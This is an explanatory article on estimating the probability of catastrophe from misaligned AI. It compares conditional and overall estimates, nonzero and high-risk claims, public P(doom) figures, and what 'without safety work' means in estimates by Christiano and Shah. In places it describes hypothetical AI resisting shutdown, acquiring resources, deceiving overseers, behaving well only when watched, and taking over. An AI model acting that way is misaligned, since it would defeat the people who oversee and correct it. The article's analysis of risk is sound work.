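# The probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI without safety work, and the difference between high and nonzero risk

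## What is being estimated

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Some researchers think a sufficiently capable one could kill everyone or take permanent control of the world, and many of them estimate the probability of such a catastrophe. Their estimates differ enormously, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions. Some assume that companies and governments will work hard to prevent the catastrophe, while others assume they will do little or nothing.

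Catastrophe here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Safety work means the technical research, testing, company practices and regulation intended to prevent misaligned AI from causing a catastrophe.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Paul Christiano, who had earlier run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, defined alignment as the AI trying to do what you want it to do. This definition concerns a system's aims and not its competence, so a system that tries to help but makes mistakes is still aligned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from misuse, where people use AI to do harm on purpose, and from systemic risks, which build up as AI spreads through an economy and a political system even if no single AI system behaves badly.

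Older writing calls a dangerous misaligned system "unfriendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, still used the term when he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which premises of the argument for the danger he denied. Caplan (2016) published the list with his replies, and it gives a fair idea of why people are afraid. One premise is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a capable AI is not automatically nice (Caplan agreed with that much). Another is that an AI could hurt people without hating them. If its goal is to make paperclips, for example, it could use the atoms in human bodies. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from a further idea, the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, in which a machine smart enough to make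 itself smarter would then find more ways to improve and would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

### Credence and conditional probability

Any figure for the probability of an AI catastrophe is a credence, meaning a probability that expresses how confident a person is, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Yudkowsky (2006) contrasted this with asteroid strikes, for which actuarial statistics support a small annual probability.

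Credences can be conditional. Suppose a cook puts a pan of milk on the stove. She thinks it will boil over with probability 90% if she leaves the kitchen, and with probability 2% if she stays and watches it. Each of these is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. In symbols, the 90% is P(boils over | she leaves). She also thinks there is a 10% chance that a phone call will take her out of the room. Her credence that the milk will boil over, all things considered, is then

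0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.108,

or about 11%. If she tells a friend only the 11%, he cannot work back to the 90%. He does not know whether she thinks milk rarely boils over or trusts herself to watch the pan.

For AI, an overall estimate is the probability of catastrophe given the safety work the estimator expects to happen, like the cook's 11%. A no-safety-work estimate is the probability of catastrophe if nobody did that work, like her 90%. Two people could share a no-safety-work estimate of 90% but give overall estimates of 10% and 80%, because one trusts companies and governments to do the work well and the other doesn't.

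### The four parts of an estimate

A complete estimate specifies the outcome, the date by which it would happen, and the assumptions made about AI progress and safety work.

An estimate has to define the outcome because the common words for it have no fixed meaning. Grey and Segerie apply "catastrophic" to events that affect roughly 10% of the world's population and still allow recovery, and they reserve "existential" for those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. By their definitions, a terrible pandemic could be a catastrophe. Extinction is a much narrower outcome, and permanent loss of control falls somewhere between the two, since people might live on under AI rule. The estimate also has to specify the cause, because a figure for "catastrophe from AI" may include terrorists who use an AI system to design a pathogen, which is a different problem from a system with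 the wrong aims.

The probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is at least as high as the probability of one by 2035, and may be far higher. Some estimators instead count from an event, such as the arrival of AI that can do all human work, so their figures don't refer to any particular calendar year.

Assumptions about AI progress can hide much disagreement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts published expert views into three groups. The first expects superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best human minds across all domains) and humanity's loss of control over it. The second mostly agrees about its pace and power, but thinks that whoever builds it will be able to control it and will dominate everyone else. The third expects AI to replace a lot of human labour without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order, partly because its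 members expect slower progress.

Someone who thinks control is feasible and someone who expects slower progress might both put the probability of catastrophe at 5%. The second person might, to use invented figures, give superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving this century and misaligned superintelligence a 50% chance of causing catastrophe. New evidence of fast progress should change that person's estimate a lot, but should hardly change the estimate of someone who already expected fast progress.

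Of the assumptions behind an estimate, people most often leave out the one about safety work. "No safety work" can also mean several things, from no further research to no effort of any kind.

### One person's figures

Christiano gave an unusually full set of estimates in 2023, after people misinterpreted a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* reported that Christiano told the "Bankless" podcast there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and about a 50/50 chance of "doom". The headline used only the top of the 10–20% range and called the outcome an "apocalypse".

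Christiano then posted a longer list, which a reader reproduced together with charts in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*. The indented rows add up to the row above them.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability, 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| – later, by smarter AI that those systems build | 7% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
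| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |
| – AI takeover (as above) | 22% |
| – additional extinction risk (the 9% above) | 9% |
| – other ways, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |

Christiano's probability of "doom" could be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what the word means. The 22%, his estimate for AI takeover, is the closest to the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI. By takeover he means that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to build systems that share human values or care much about helping. He thinks this is bad in expectation, though it need not kill anyone. The 46% covers much more, including disasters that people bring on themselves during very rapid technological change.

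None of the rows is strictly an estimate of extinction. Christiano told a commenter that "most humans die" meant more than half, and he conceded that he had been imprecise when he carried the 9% over into the last group as "extinction". On his figures, at least half of all takeovers would kill most people. The 11% is half of the 22% for takeover, but it counts only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, whereas the takeover row has no stated deadline.

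A commenter on the charts objected to the word "irreversibly". An AI-backed dictator might rule for a thousand years and then fall. That future would be dreadful, but the 46% would not include it. Any definition that requires a permanent loss of control also excludes such futures.

The periods in the dated rows begin when somebody builds powerful AI, which Christiano defines as AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The estimates are therefore conditional on powerful AI being built, whenever that happens. Estimating the chance that most humans will have died by 2050 would require combining the 20% with a forecast of when powerful AI arrives, and the result would very likely be lower than 20%.

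When readers asked about safety work, Christiano explained that all the figures in the table are overall estimates, which take into account that people will do their best to prevent the danger. He put the probability of takeover by AI systems that humans build at about 50% if there were no effort to avoid it, compared with 15% in the table. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he expected takeover eventually, with a probability of perhaps 80–90%, provided nothing else went wrong first. He also doubted that "no effort" describes a fully coherent situation. Still, the difference of 35 percentage points between his 15% and 50% estimates comes entirely from the assumption about safety work.

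Christiano told readers to treat his probabilities as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% had much to do with his daily work, and he advised against deferring even to that. The difference between his 20% and his 22% is therefore meaningless, but the gap between 15% and 50% is larger than the daily swing he described and probably reflects something he believes.

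### Public P(doom) figures

Most public figures come with far less explanation. People usually call them P(doom), an informal name for a person's probability of catastrophe from AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published on 9 September 2026, collected several:

- Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chances at 99.99%.
- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 10–25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome".
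- Elon Musk has said around 20%.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has more recently said 10–20%.
- Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no number, and says that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Axios does not date the individual statements, so September 2026 is only the latest possible date for each. The reports are also second-hand, and the speakers may have said more at the time.

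As reported, none of the five gives a date or states what they assume about AI progress and safety work. The outcome is vague too. Axios points out that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Amodei's "catastrophic outcome" could cover any of these, and neither Musk's figure nor Hinton's comes with a definition. The article also describes two routes to disaster, the deliberate use of AI as a weapon and the loss of control over AI, but doesn't indicate how any of the five would divide their figure between them. To interpret LeCun's comparison, a reader also needs to know how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is, and over what period.

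This makes the gaps between the figures hard to interpret. Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves almost no room for safety work to succeed if it is an overall estimate, but if it assumes no safety work, he could still be hopeful about prevention. Musk's 20% falls within Amodei's range, but one might mean extinction within a decade and the other loss of control at any time. Surveys remove some of this ambiguity because many people answer the same question. Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", and LeCun also calls any figure a wild guess.

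The same Axios article reports that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. Unlike the percentages, this claim specifies both an outcome and a time frame, but it doesn't indicate how large the chance is.

### Where the conditional wording comes from

The idea that AI is dangerous unless people take steps to make it safe was already in print in the 2000s. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) listed several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. He defined these as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He also wrote of an imagined chess-playing robot, "Without special precautions, it will resist being turned off". Both statements describe how a system will tend to behave if its designers don't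 take precautions. A catastrophe would require more, such as the system having enough power to act on those tendencies.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, imagined an AI able to rearrange matter on a vast scale, and wrote that this would be fatal for people if the AI did not choose its actions specifically by how they affected living things. He also wrote, in the draft of the chapter, that not knowing how to build a friendly AI "is not deadly, of itself", so long as the builders know that they don't know. He thought the obvious path to global catastrophe was a mistaken belief that the AI would be friendly. On this wording, people can survive their ignorance if it leads them to hold back, and a great deal of safety work might not help if it only made them overconfident.

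In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether doom is the default outcome. Answering yes means making the default claim, that catastrophe will happen unless someone acts to prevent it. Much public discussion after the book used weaker language. The encyclopedia article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* quotes a warning from the journal *Nature* in April 2016 that machines which outperform humans across the board "could self-improve beyond our control". A person can accept that this is possible without accepting the default claim.

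None of these wordings gives a probability. "Unless explicitly counteracted" and "default" suggest a high one, but only if nobody takes the precaution, and they don't indicate how likely people are to take it. Writers still use the language of defaults. Grey and Segerie wrote in 2025 that good futures are possible, "but they don't happen by default", and a reader can agree with this while expecting people to do what is needed.

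## The difference between a high risk and a nonzero risk

The researchers who acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of human extinction made one of the weakest claims that anyone can make about a risk. Write P(C) for the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI, with a date and a set of assumptions already fixed. The nonzero claim is

P(C) > 0,

and the high-risk claim is

P(C) > t,

where t is some substantial level that the speaker ought to state. If t is 50%, the high-risk claim means that catastrophe is more likely than not.

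Anyone who accepts that the risk is high must also accept that it is nonzero, but the reverse is not true. Knowing only that the risk is nonzero tells you almost nothing about its size, because one in a billion and 99% are both above zero.

One person can also claim that the risk is high under some conditions and not others. Christiano estimates an 80–90% probability of AI takeover in a world that never tries to prevent it, but 22% in the world he expects.

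### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people never to give a probability of 0 to anything that is logically possible. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

The rule comes from Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The theorem multiplies the old odds of a hypothesis by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Lindley's example was the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose a woman gives this a probability of one in a million, and an astronaut then brings back a sample that is a thousand times more likely if the moon is cheese than if it isn't. Her probability rises to about one in a thousand, and a second, independent sample of the same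 kind raises it to about 50%. If she had started at exactly 0, her probability would stay at 0 however many samples came back, because a thousand times 0 is 0.

A catastrophe from misaligned AI is logically possible, so by Cromwell's rule everyone should give it a probability above zero, including people who think the worry is silly. That makes "the risk is nonzero" a very weak claim. A person who accepts it is open to evidence of the risk but may not have any.

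### What would support or refute each claim

One coherent route to catastrophe is enough to support the claim that the risk is nonzero, even if that route is unlikely. For example, an AI system might acquire resources, resist being turned off and end up more powerful than its makers. Experiments in which real systems misbehave can help by showing that a step on the route can happen.

The high-risk claim is much harder to establish. If catastrophe is more than 50% likely, the combined probability of all the ways to avoid it must be less than 50%. Progress might stall, alignment might turn out to be easy, companies might catch a dangerous system in testing, or governments might stop anyone from building it. An argument for high risk must show that all of these are likely to fail together, not just that each could fail. For example, if four independent safeguards each had a hypothetical 70%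 chance of failing, the chance that all four would fail is only 24%. A single route to catastrophe can establish the claim only if that route is more than 50% likely.

To refute the claim that the risk is nonzero, someone would have to prove that catastrophe is impossible. Nobody has such a proof, and a careful reader of one would still assign catastrophe a small probability in case the proof contained a mistake. Refuting the claim that the risk is high only requires showing that safety has a probability of at least 50%, through either one route or several less likely ones combined. Higher estimates of the risk are easier to refute. For example, a route to safety with a one-in-a-thousand chance would be enough to refute Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%.

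Yampolskiy's reasoning illustrates the difference between a high risk and a nonzero risk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the premises and conclusions of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. In its reconstruction, Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. He compares such a guarantee to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require keeping the most complex software ever made free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

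By itself, the impossibility of a guarantee supports only the nonzero claim. It could lead to the high-risk claim if the danger keeps recurring. If the probability of catastrophe in any one year is r, and r never changes, the probability of a catastrophe within n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With r at 1%, this comes to 63% over a century and more than 99.99% over a thousand years. With r at one in a million, it is only about 0.1% over a thousand years. The long-run risk therefore depends heavily on the size of the yearly risk and on whether it falls as people learn. Yampolskiy's reasons for thinking it won't fall are that the systems will keep modifying themselves and that there is no second chance after an existential failure. But these are forecasts, and they could be wrong even if he is right that safety can't be guaranteed.

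In the same study, LeCun concludes that the risks are overstated and manageable. He expects developers to proceed gradually, breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and people to have AI assistants that block attacks by other AI systems. If these expectations are likely enough to hold, the high-risk claim is false, but the risk is still nonzero because calling it manageable doesn't rule out catastrophe.

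Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. The researchers also paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from across the podcast. The language models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory, while in the other 18% one person could apparently have held both conclusions. A machine classification of podcast conversations is only a rough guide, but it suggests that some apparent opponents are making compatible claims.

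### From "possible" to "probable", and from "unproven" to "negligible"

A detailed story of catastrophe can convince people that the catastrophe is likely when it shows only that it is possible. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to a related argument in a Bloomberg column, which Advisor Perspectives (2023) republished on 20 November. As he describes it, people who worry about AI ask for your probability of an existential risk. Because zero is obviously the wrong answer, they then suggest that a nonzero risk of total extinction calls for great caution.

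Cowen accepts that the probability is above zero, and he is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from this alone. A worried person can support it by arguing that the probability is large, or that extinction would be bad enough to justify caution even if it is unlikely. The second argument leads to a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, in which tiny probabilities of enormous losses seem to determine every decision. That argument may justify precautions, but it gives no reason to think catastrophe is more likely.

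The opposite mistake is to treat a risk as negligible because nobody has shown it to be likely. Price (2023), a philosopher, quotes a *Nature* editorial that contrasted "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "actual risks", and a *Washington Post* piece that dismissed the danger as "a purely hypothetical risk". But a nuclear war between superpowers is also hypothetical. The word describes the kind of evidence available for a risk, not its probability. The *Nature* editorial could still be right about priorities, since people might reasonably want to deal with AI's present harms first even if they put the probability of extinction at 5%.

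Scott Alexander's 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* gives an example of this mistake from the start of the coronavirus pandemic. Doctors looked for studies of whether the virus could spread between people, found none, and announced that there was no evidence that it could, even though there was also no evidence that it couldn't. Alexander allows that missing evidence sometimes justifies doubt. If nothing suggests that a drug cures cancer, he assumes it doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer. It is much harder to say what "most things" would be for AI.

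### From "nobody knows" to 50%

Some people think that if nobody knows whether a catastrophe will happen, its probability must be 50%. Alexander recommends 50% for someone who is totally uncertain about a statement. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", where the words are made up, so nothing favours yes over no.

People aren't completely ignorant about whether misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe, because they understand the claim and know something about the world. A 50% estimate based on ignorance also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. An even split between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 50%, but an even split among extinction, permanent AI rule over living people and continued human control gives 67%, because the first two are both catastrophes, and ignorance can't justify both figures.

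Alexander's own estimate is a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction. He mentions 50% only to argue that anyone who claims to know nothing and still gives a low probability must have some further reason for it and should say what it is. That seems right, and it applies equally to someone who claims to know nothing and gives 90%.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander calls the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy. He accused Cowen of committing it in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Cowen argued there that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, and described existential risk from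 AI as a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

Alexander considers three ways to turn this into an argument, and tests them on an imaginary case in which astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Hardly anyone would take their ignorance about the aliens as a reason not to worry.

The argument might rest on a base rate, meaning how often similar things have killed everyone. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near 0%. Alexander replies that one could instead count the roughly dozen times that a human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent species. By his account, the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time, which suggests a rate near 100%. His prehistory is rough, but he only needs to show that choosing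 one comparison over the other requires an argument, which Cowen hadn't given.

Catastrophe covers a whole class of scenarios, so its probability can be high even if each scenario is very unlikely. Suppose there are 200 specific futures, each with a probability of 0.5%, and 40 of them end in catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then 20%. Cowen's argument therefore fails if he means instead that catastrophe is one scenario among very many. The remaining interpretation is that an unproven danger counts as zero risk, which is the mistake the doctors made about the coronavirus.

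Alexander is right about the probability, because being agnostic about the future can't make a risk small. But much of Cowen's post is about what to do, and his arguments there are better. He thinks the long period of American safety and slow technological change is ending anyway, so keeping things as they are isn't an option. He also suspects that people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated world would hold together. If he is right, people who have argued about AI for years probably overestimate the risk somewhat, although nobody knows by how much.

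Cowen's Bloomberg column, published several months later and not as a direct reply to Alexander, goes further and argues that AI will probably lower the total risk to humanity, because better science would help against pandemics and other dangers. To use invented figures, if those other dangers carry a 10% risk without AI, and AI would cut that to 3% while adding a 5% risk of its own, the total would fall to about 8%. This is at least the sort of specific case Alexander had asked for. Cowen concedes in Advisor Perspectives that nobody can measure whether AI raises or lowers the total. His argument also works only if the risk from AI is fairly low. If it were 50%, AI could eliminate every other danger and still leave humanity much worse off. He therefore has to reject the high-risk claim, and he can't do that on the basis of radical agnosticism.

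Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Sceptics often say that people who predict disaster should have to prove it. Cowen points out that the pessimists have nothing like the large body of peer-reviewed research that supports concern about climate change, and still want to stop a major technology. He adds that financial markets show no sign that investors expect doom, and that most of the pessimists he asks haven't changed their own investments. The market evidence, from 2023, counts against the idea that investors widely expected imminent catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about a 5% risk spread over several decades, which might hardly affect prices.

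A more general version of this position is that people would have lost many useful inventions if inventors had always had to prove them safe. Nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like for an advanced AI system, so demanding one might amount to banning the technology.

Others argue that AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe, as the makers of bridges and children's toys already do. The companies know most about their own systems and are best able to test them, and they have less reason to look for danger if outsiders have to prove it first. In a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, Vredenburgh explains that people in most debates assume humanity will survive and then ask how probable a catastrophe is. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what might save it. Anyone who starts from that assumption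 will expect sceptics of the danger to justify their view.

A person's initial estimate of the risk matters a lot when the evidence is weak. Suppose two people see evidence that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If both reason correctly, the one who began at 50% moves to 75%, while the one who began at 1% moves to only about 3%.

What to believe about the risk and what to permit are separate questions. Anyone who gives a probability should defend it, whether it is 90% or 0.1%. A very low estimate is a substantive claim about the world, and scepticism alone does not justify it. What to permit depends on the stakes as well as the probability. No company could ever prove that the risk is zero, but a government could ask companies to show that it is below a stated level, which they might or might not manage.

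### Public statements that the risk is "not zero"

Asked about the odds of human extinction from AI, Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said "It's not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing (Royle, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer signed a statement*, 6 August 2026). This commits her only to a nonzero risk, which could be 0.01% or 60%, and she gave no timeframe. She had also signed a 2023 Center for AI Safety statement that compared the seriousness of the extinction risk to that of nuclear war, but it gave no probability either.

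Ibrahim told Royle that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk. She added that if people do nothing to reduce the dangers or invest in the benefits, they will end up "exactly where we don't want to go". That sounds close to the default claim, but she didn't say whether she meant extinction or something milder.

Cowen accepts the same minimum when he says that "zero is obviously not the right answer." He also considers AI no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, stray asteroids or nuclear war, but those risks are so different from one another that the comparison doesn't produce a number. Alexander complained about this kind of wording in Cowen's earlier post, arguing that "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33% and lets a speaker tell people not to worry without being accused of dismissing the danger.

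Public denials of the nonzero claim are rare, but Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, made one in September 2026. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he put the chance that 2030 will be the end of the world at 0%. Taken literally, this breaks Cromwell's rule, although in conversation "0%" often means "too small to bother about". He argued that such predictions are "not grounded in science", which is a reason to distrust a high number but can't establish a probability of zero. His denial also covers only the next few years, so it is compatible with any view about 2040. Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* notes that he doesn't regard AI as free of risk.

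Huang was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had written that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. The statement is frightening, but "could" implies only that the developers think the probability of this happening before 2030 is above zero.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next ten years at more than 10%, according to Attack of the Fanboy. This estimate specifies an outcome, a period and a minimum probability, but not what he assumes about safety work. News coverage can blur such a claim. The Tom's Hardware headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* combines the number with "could", and a 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone is a much weaker claim than a 10% chance that it does.

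Amodei used to give single probabilities of catastrophe, but he now prefers to say that the risk depends on what people do. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports a CNN interview from September 2026 in which he said he gave "unconditional probabilities" because they were an easy way to express his view that there is some chance of things going wrong, "but it's not all that high". He said the risk could be very low with responsible development and good oversight, but high if companies race each other. He thinks going too slowly would also make it very high, because the wrong people would then control the technology, so the risk he describes includes more than misaligned AI. He does not say how likely each of these paths is.

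### Between 1% and 20%

Many researchers' estimates fall between about 1% and 20%, a range that neither "high" nor "nonzero" describes well. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% expects humanity to avoid it, and so rejects the high-risk claim if the threshold t is 50%. But 10% is also a hundred million times larger than one in a billion, and "nonzero" doesn't distinguish between them. Most people would be alarmed by a 10% chance of dying in an operation, even though they would probably survive.

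Hinton's 10–20% falls in this range. Royle describes it as the odds of human extinction within three decades, a timeframe that Axios left out. Amodei's 25% is slightly higher, and he was apparently thinking of figures like this one when he said "not all that high". Others would call the same number high, which is a good reason to state t.

One explanation for the clustering is that people divide their confidence between two accounts of the future. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that the worried account of AI is broadly right, in which case catastrophe has a probability of 50%. Otherwise she puts it at 1%. Her total is

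0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.1325,

or about 13%. To get well below 1%, she would have to be very confident that the worried account is wrong, and to get above 50% she would have to be confident that it is right. The arguments so far don't seem strong enough to justify either for most people.

The possibility of error also raises very low estimates. If an analysis puts the risk at one in a million, but has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake, and the risk would be 20% if it did, then the probability of catastrophe is about 1%, nearly all of it from the chance of a mistake.

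Another, less flattering explanation is that 10% is a natural first reaction to a danger that sounds plausible but that nobody knows how to assess. Research on an easier problem would soon move the figure, usually towards zero, but the risk from misaligned AI is hard to study, so people may stay near the number they started with. Someone who believes 10% should think there is a 90% chance that the danger will prove to be a false alarm if the question is ever settled. That is no reason to ignore the risk in the meantime, because nobody can yet tell whether the danger is real.

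Some figures, such as Christiano's 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build, are in this range only because the estimator expects people to work on the problem.

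## What "without safety work" can mean

The probability of catastrophe "without safety work" depends on which work the estimator assumes is not done. Christiano estimates a 50% chance of takeover if nobody tries to avoid it. Other researchers exclude much less work, so some of the apparent disagreement about AI risk comes from different assumptions about how much work is done.

### Four baselines

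Estimators use at least four baselines, meaning situations that they describe as having no safety work or no further safety work:

- **No effort of any kind.** Nobody tries to make AI systems do what people want.
- **Commercial effort only.** Companies fix the faults that would cost them money, and nothing else.
- **Today's effort.** Existing research, testing and regulation carry on but don't grow.
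- **No extra effort by people motivated by long-term risk.** Ordinary researchers, companies and governments deal with problems as they arise, without help from people who joined the field because they fear for humanity's long-run future.

Christiano doubted that the idea of a world with no safety work at all is fully coherent, perhaps because such a world is hard to imagine. A company that sells a chatbot has to train it to follow instructions, or nobody would buy it. Under Christiano's definition, this training is alignment work because it is an attempt to get the AI to do what its users want. Without any such work, AI systems might be so unhelpful that nobody would trust them with much power. Anyone who uses a baseline of no safety work therefore has to assume that companies build and deploy powerful systems anyway.

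If companies fix their AI systems only for commercial reasons, the risk depends on which faults customers notice. A company loses sales if its system gives rude or useless answers, but it may lose none for a while if the system behaves well only because it is being watched.

The amount of work that "today's effort" refers to changes every year as the field grows. The phrase can also mean either that the same number of people keep working or that everyone stops and only their finished work remains. People who say "no additional work" rarely explain which they mean, although ten more years of research at the present rate could make a big difference.

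The last baseline removes people according to their motives, so other people may replace them. If safety researchers disappeared and AI systems then began to fail in alarming ways, companies would probably hire somebody to fix them. The risk could then be much lower than if nobody responded. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* used this kind of baseline when he asked participants to imagine a catastrophe that would happen "absent any effort from the AI safety community", but that the community prevents. He wasn't asking how likely this scenario is.

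### Shah's 90%

Rohin Shah gave a well-known optimistic estimate in August 2019, when he was a PhD student at UC Berkeley. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, published by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, an interviewer asked how likely he thought things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". He said 80–90%, then settled on 90%, though he complained that this felt far too confident when nobody can predict the future.

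Shah's 10% chance of catastrophe assumes that some safety work still gets done. Near the end of the interview, he described a scenario in which the AI safety field vanishes but its past work remains, as do conscientious AI researchers who were never influenced by effective altruism or the rationalist community, the two movements from which much of the field had come. He expected things to be fine "because people will notice failures and correct them".

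The researchers in this scenario do a lot of safety work, even if they don't think of themselves as safety researchers. They test systems, investigate what went wrong and repair the cause. Shah's 90% is therefore an estimate for a world without extra effort from people motivated by long-term risk. It doesn't cover a world where nobody does any safety work.

He was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to improve gradually. A system able to cause extinction would then have weaker predecessors that failed in less serious ways, and researchers would learn from those failures. He gave the example of unfair AI systems. Once people noticed the problem, a great deal of research into fairness followed, even though companies kept using the systems.

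Shah thought that an AI system would almost certainly have to deceive people to cause extinction, because otherwise they would turn it off. He expected that people would catch an earlier system trying to deceive someone. He also expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they improved, because they would learn to use concepts that people use, such as objects, causes and deception. Both arguments depend on people looking for problems and responding when they find them.

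Shah put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more if AI jumped from below human level to vastly above it within a week, though he trusted this figure even less than his others. He put the total risk at only 10%, which implies that he thought such a jump unlikely, with a probability of at most 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. Someone who agrees with Shah on everything else but considers a sudden jump likely should be far more pessimistic.

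Readers soon noticed that the 90% figure had been described in several ways. In a post announcing the interview, Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, called it the chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". AI Impacts' summary described it more narrowly, as the chance that, without additional intervention from "current longtermists", AI would not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans". Longtermists give great moral weight to the long-run future, and "adversarially optimizing against humans" means pursuing a goal that brings the AI system into conflict with people.

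In the comments on Bergal's post, Shah preferred the narrower description. He told readers not to take the number too seriously, since at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. The 90% also leaves out some catastrophes, such as a future he described in the interview in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI systems that never deceive them, until people have little say in anything. He agreed that this would amount to losing control of the future.

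Shah's 10% risk is therefore compatible with Christiano's 50%. Shah might have given a much higher figure if the interviewers had asked about a world in which nobody fixes problems with AI. Christiano might have given a much lower one for a world in which conscientious researchers still fix them.

### The other optimists

Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, compared Shah's views with those of four other people AI Impacts had interviewed: Christiano, the AI researchers Adam Gleave and Ernest Davis, and the economist Robin Hanson. The interviewers had looked for relatively optimistic people, so the interviews can't show how common optimism was. They are more useful for learning what the optimists expected other people to do.

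Christiano said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that AI poses a large risk and that safety work is neglected and worth doing, although the phrase "safety by default" suggests that nobody needs to do anything. He was optimistic only compared with some other safety researchers. He thought people should start by assigning a low probability to any one problem making the future 10% worse, and he expected several "saving throws", a role-playing game term for chances to escape harm after something has gone wrong.

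Christiano also said that machine-learning researchers commonly expect to try many things, run into some problems and probably solve them. He thought the most important disagreement between optimists and pessimists was probably about whether this expectation is right. That disagreement is about how well people will do safety work, so optimism about it can't justify a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe in a world without safety work.

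Gleave expected researchers to take safety more seriously as powerful AI came closer, with perhaps hundreds of times more people working on it. He also expected companies to solve some of the problems, because many valuable products won't work otherwise. But Bergal reports that he thought the research community was too interested in flashy results and wouldn't concentrate on reliability until it came under strong commercial or outside pressure. He thought self-driving cars had a reasonably good safety record, but the danger there is obvious.

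AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* also records his concern that some technical problems could appear with little warning. Commercial effort would be least likely to solve these problems in time. Gleave gave about a 10% chance that safety is as hard as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believe. MIRI is associated with Yudkowsky, and its members are among the most pessimistic in the field.

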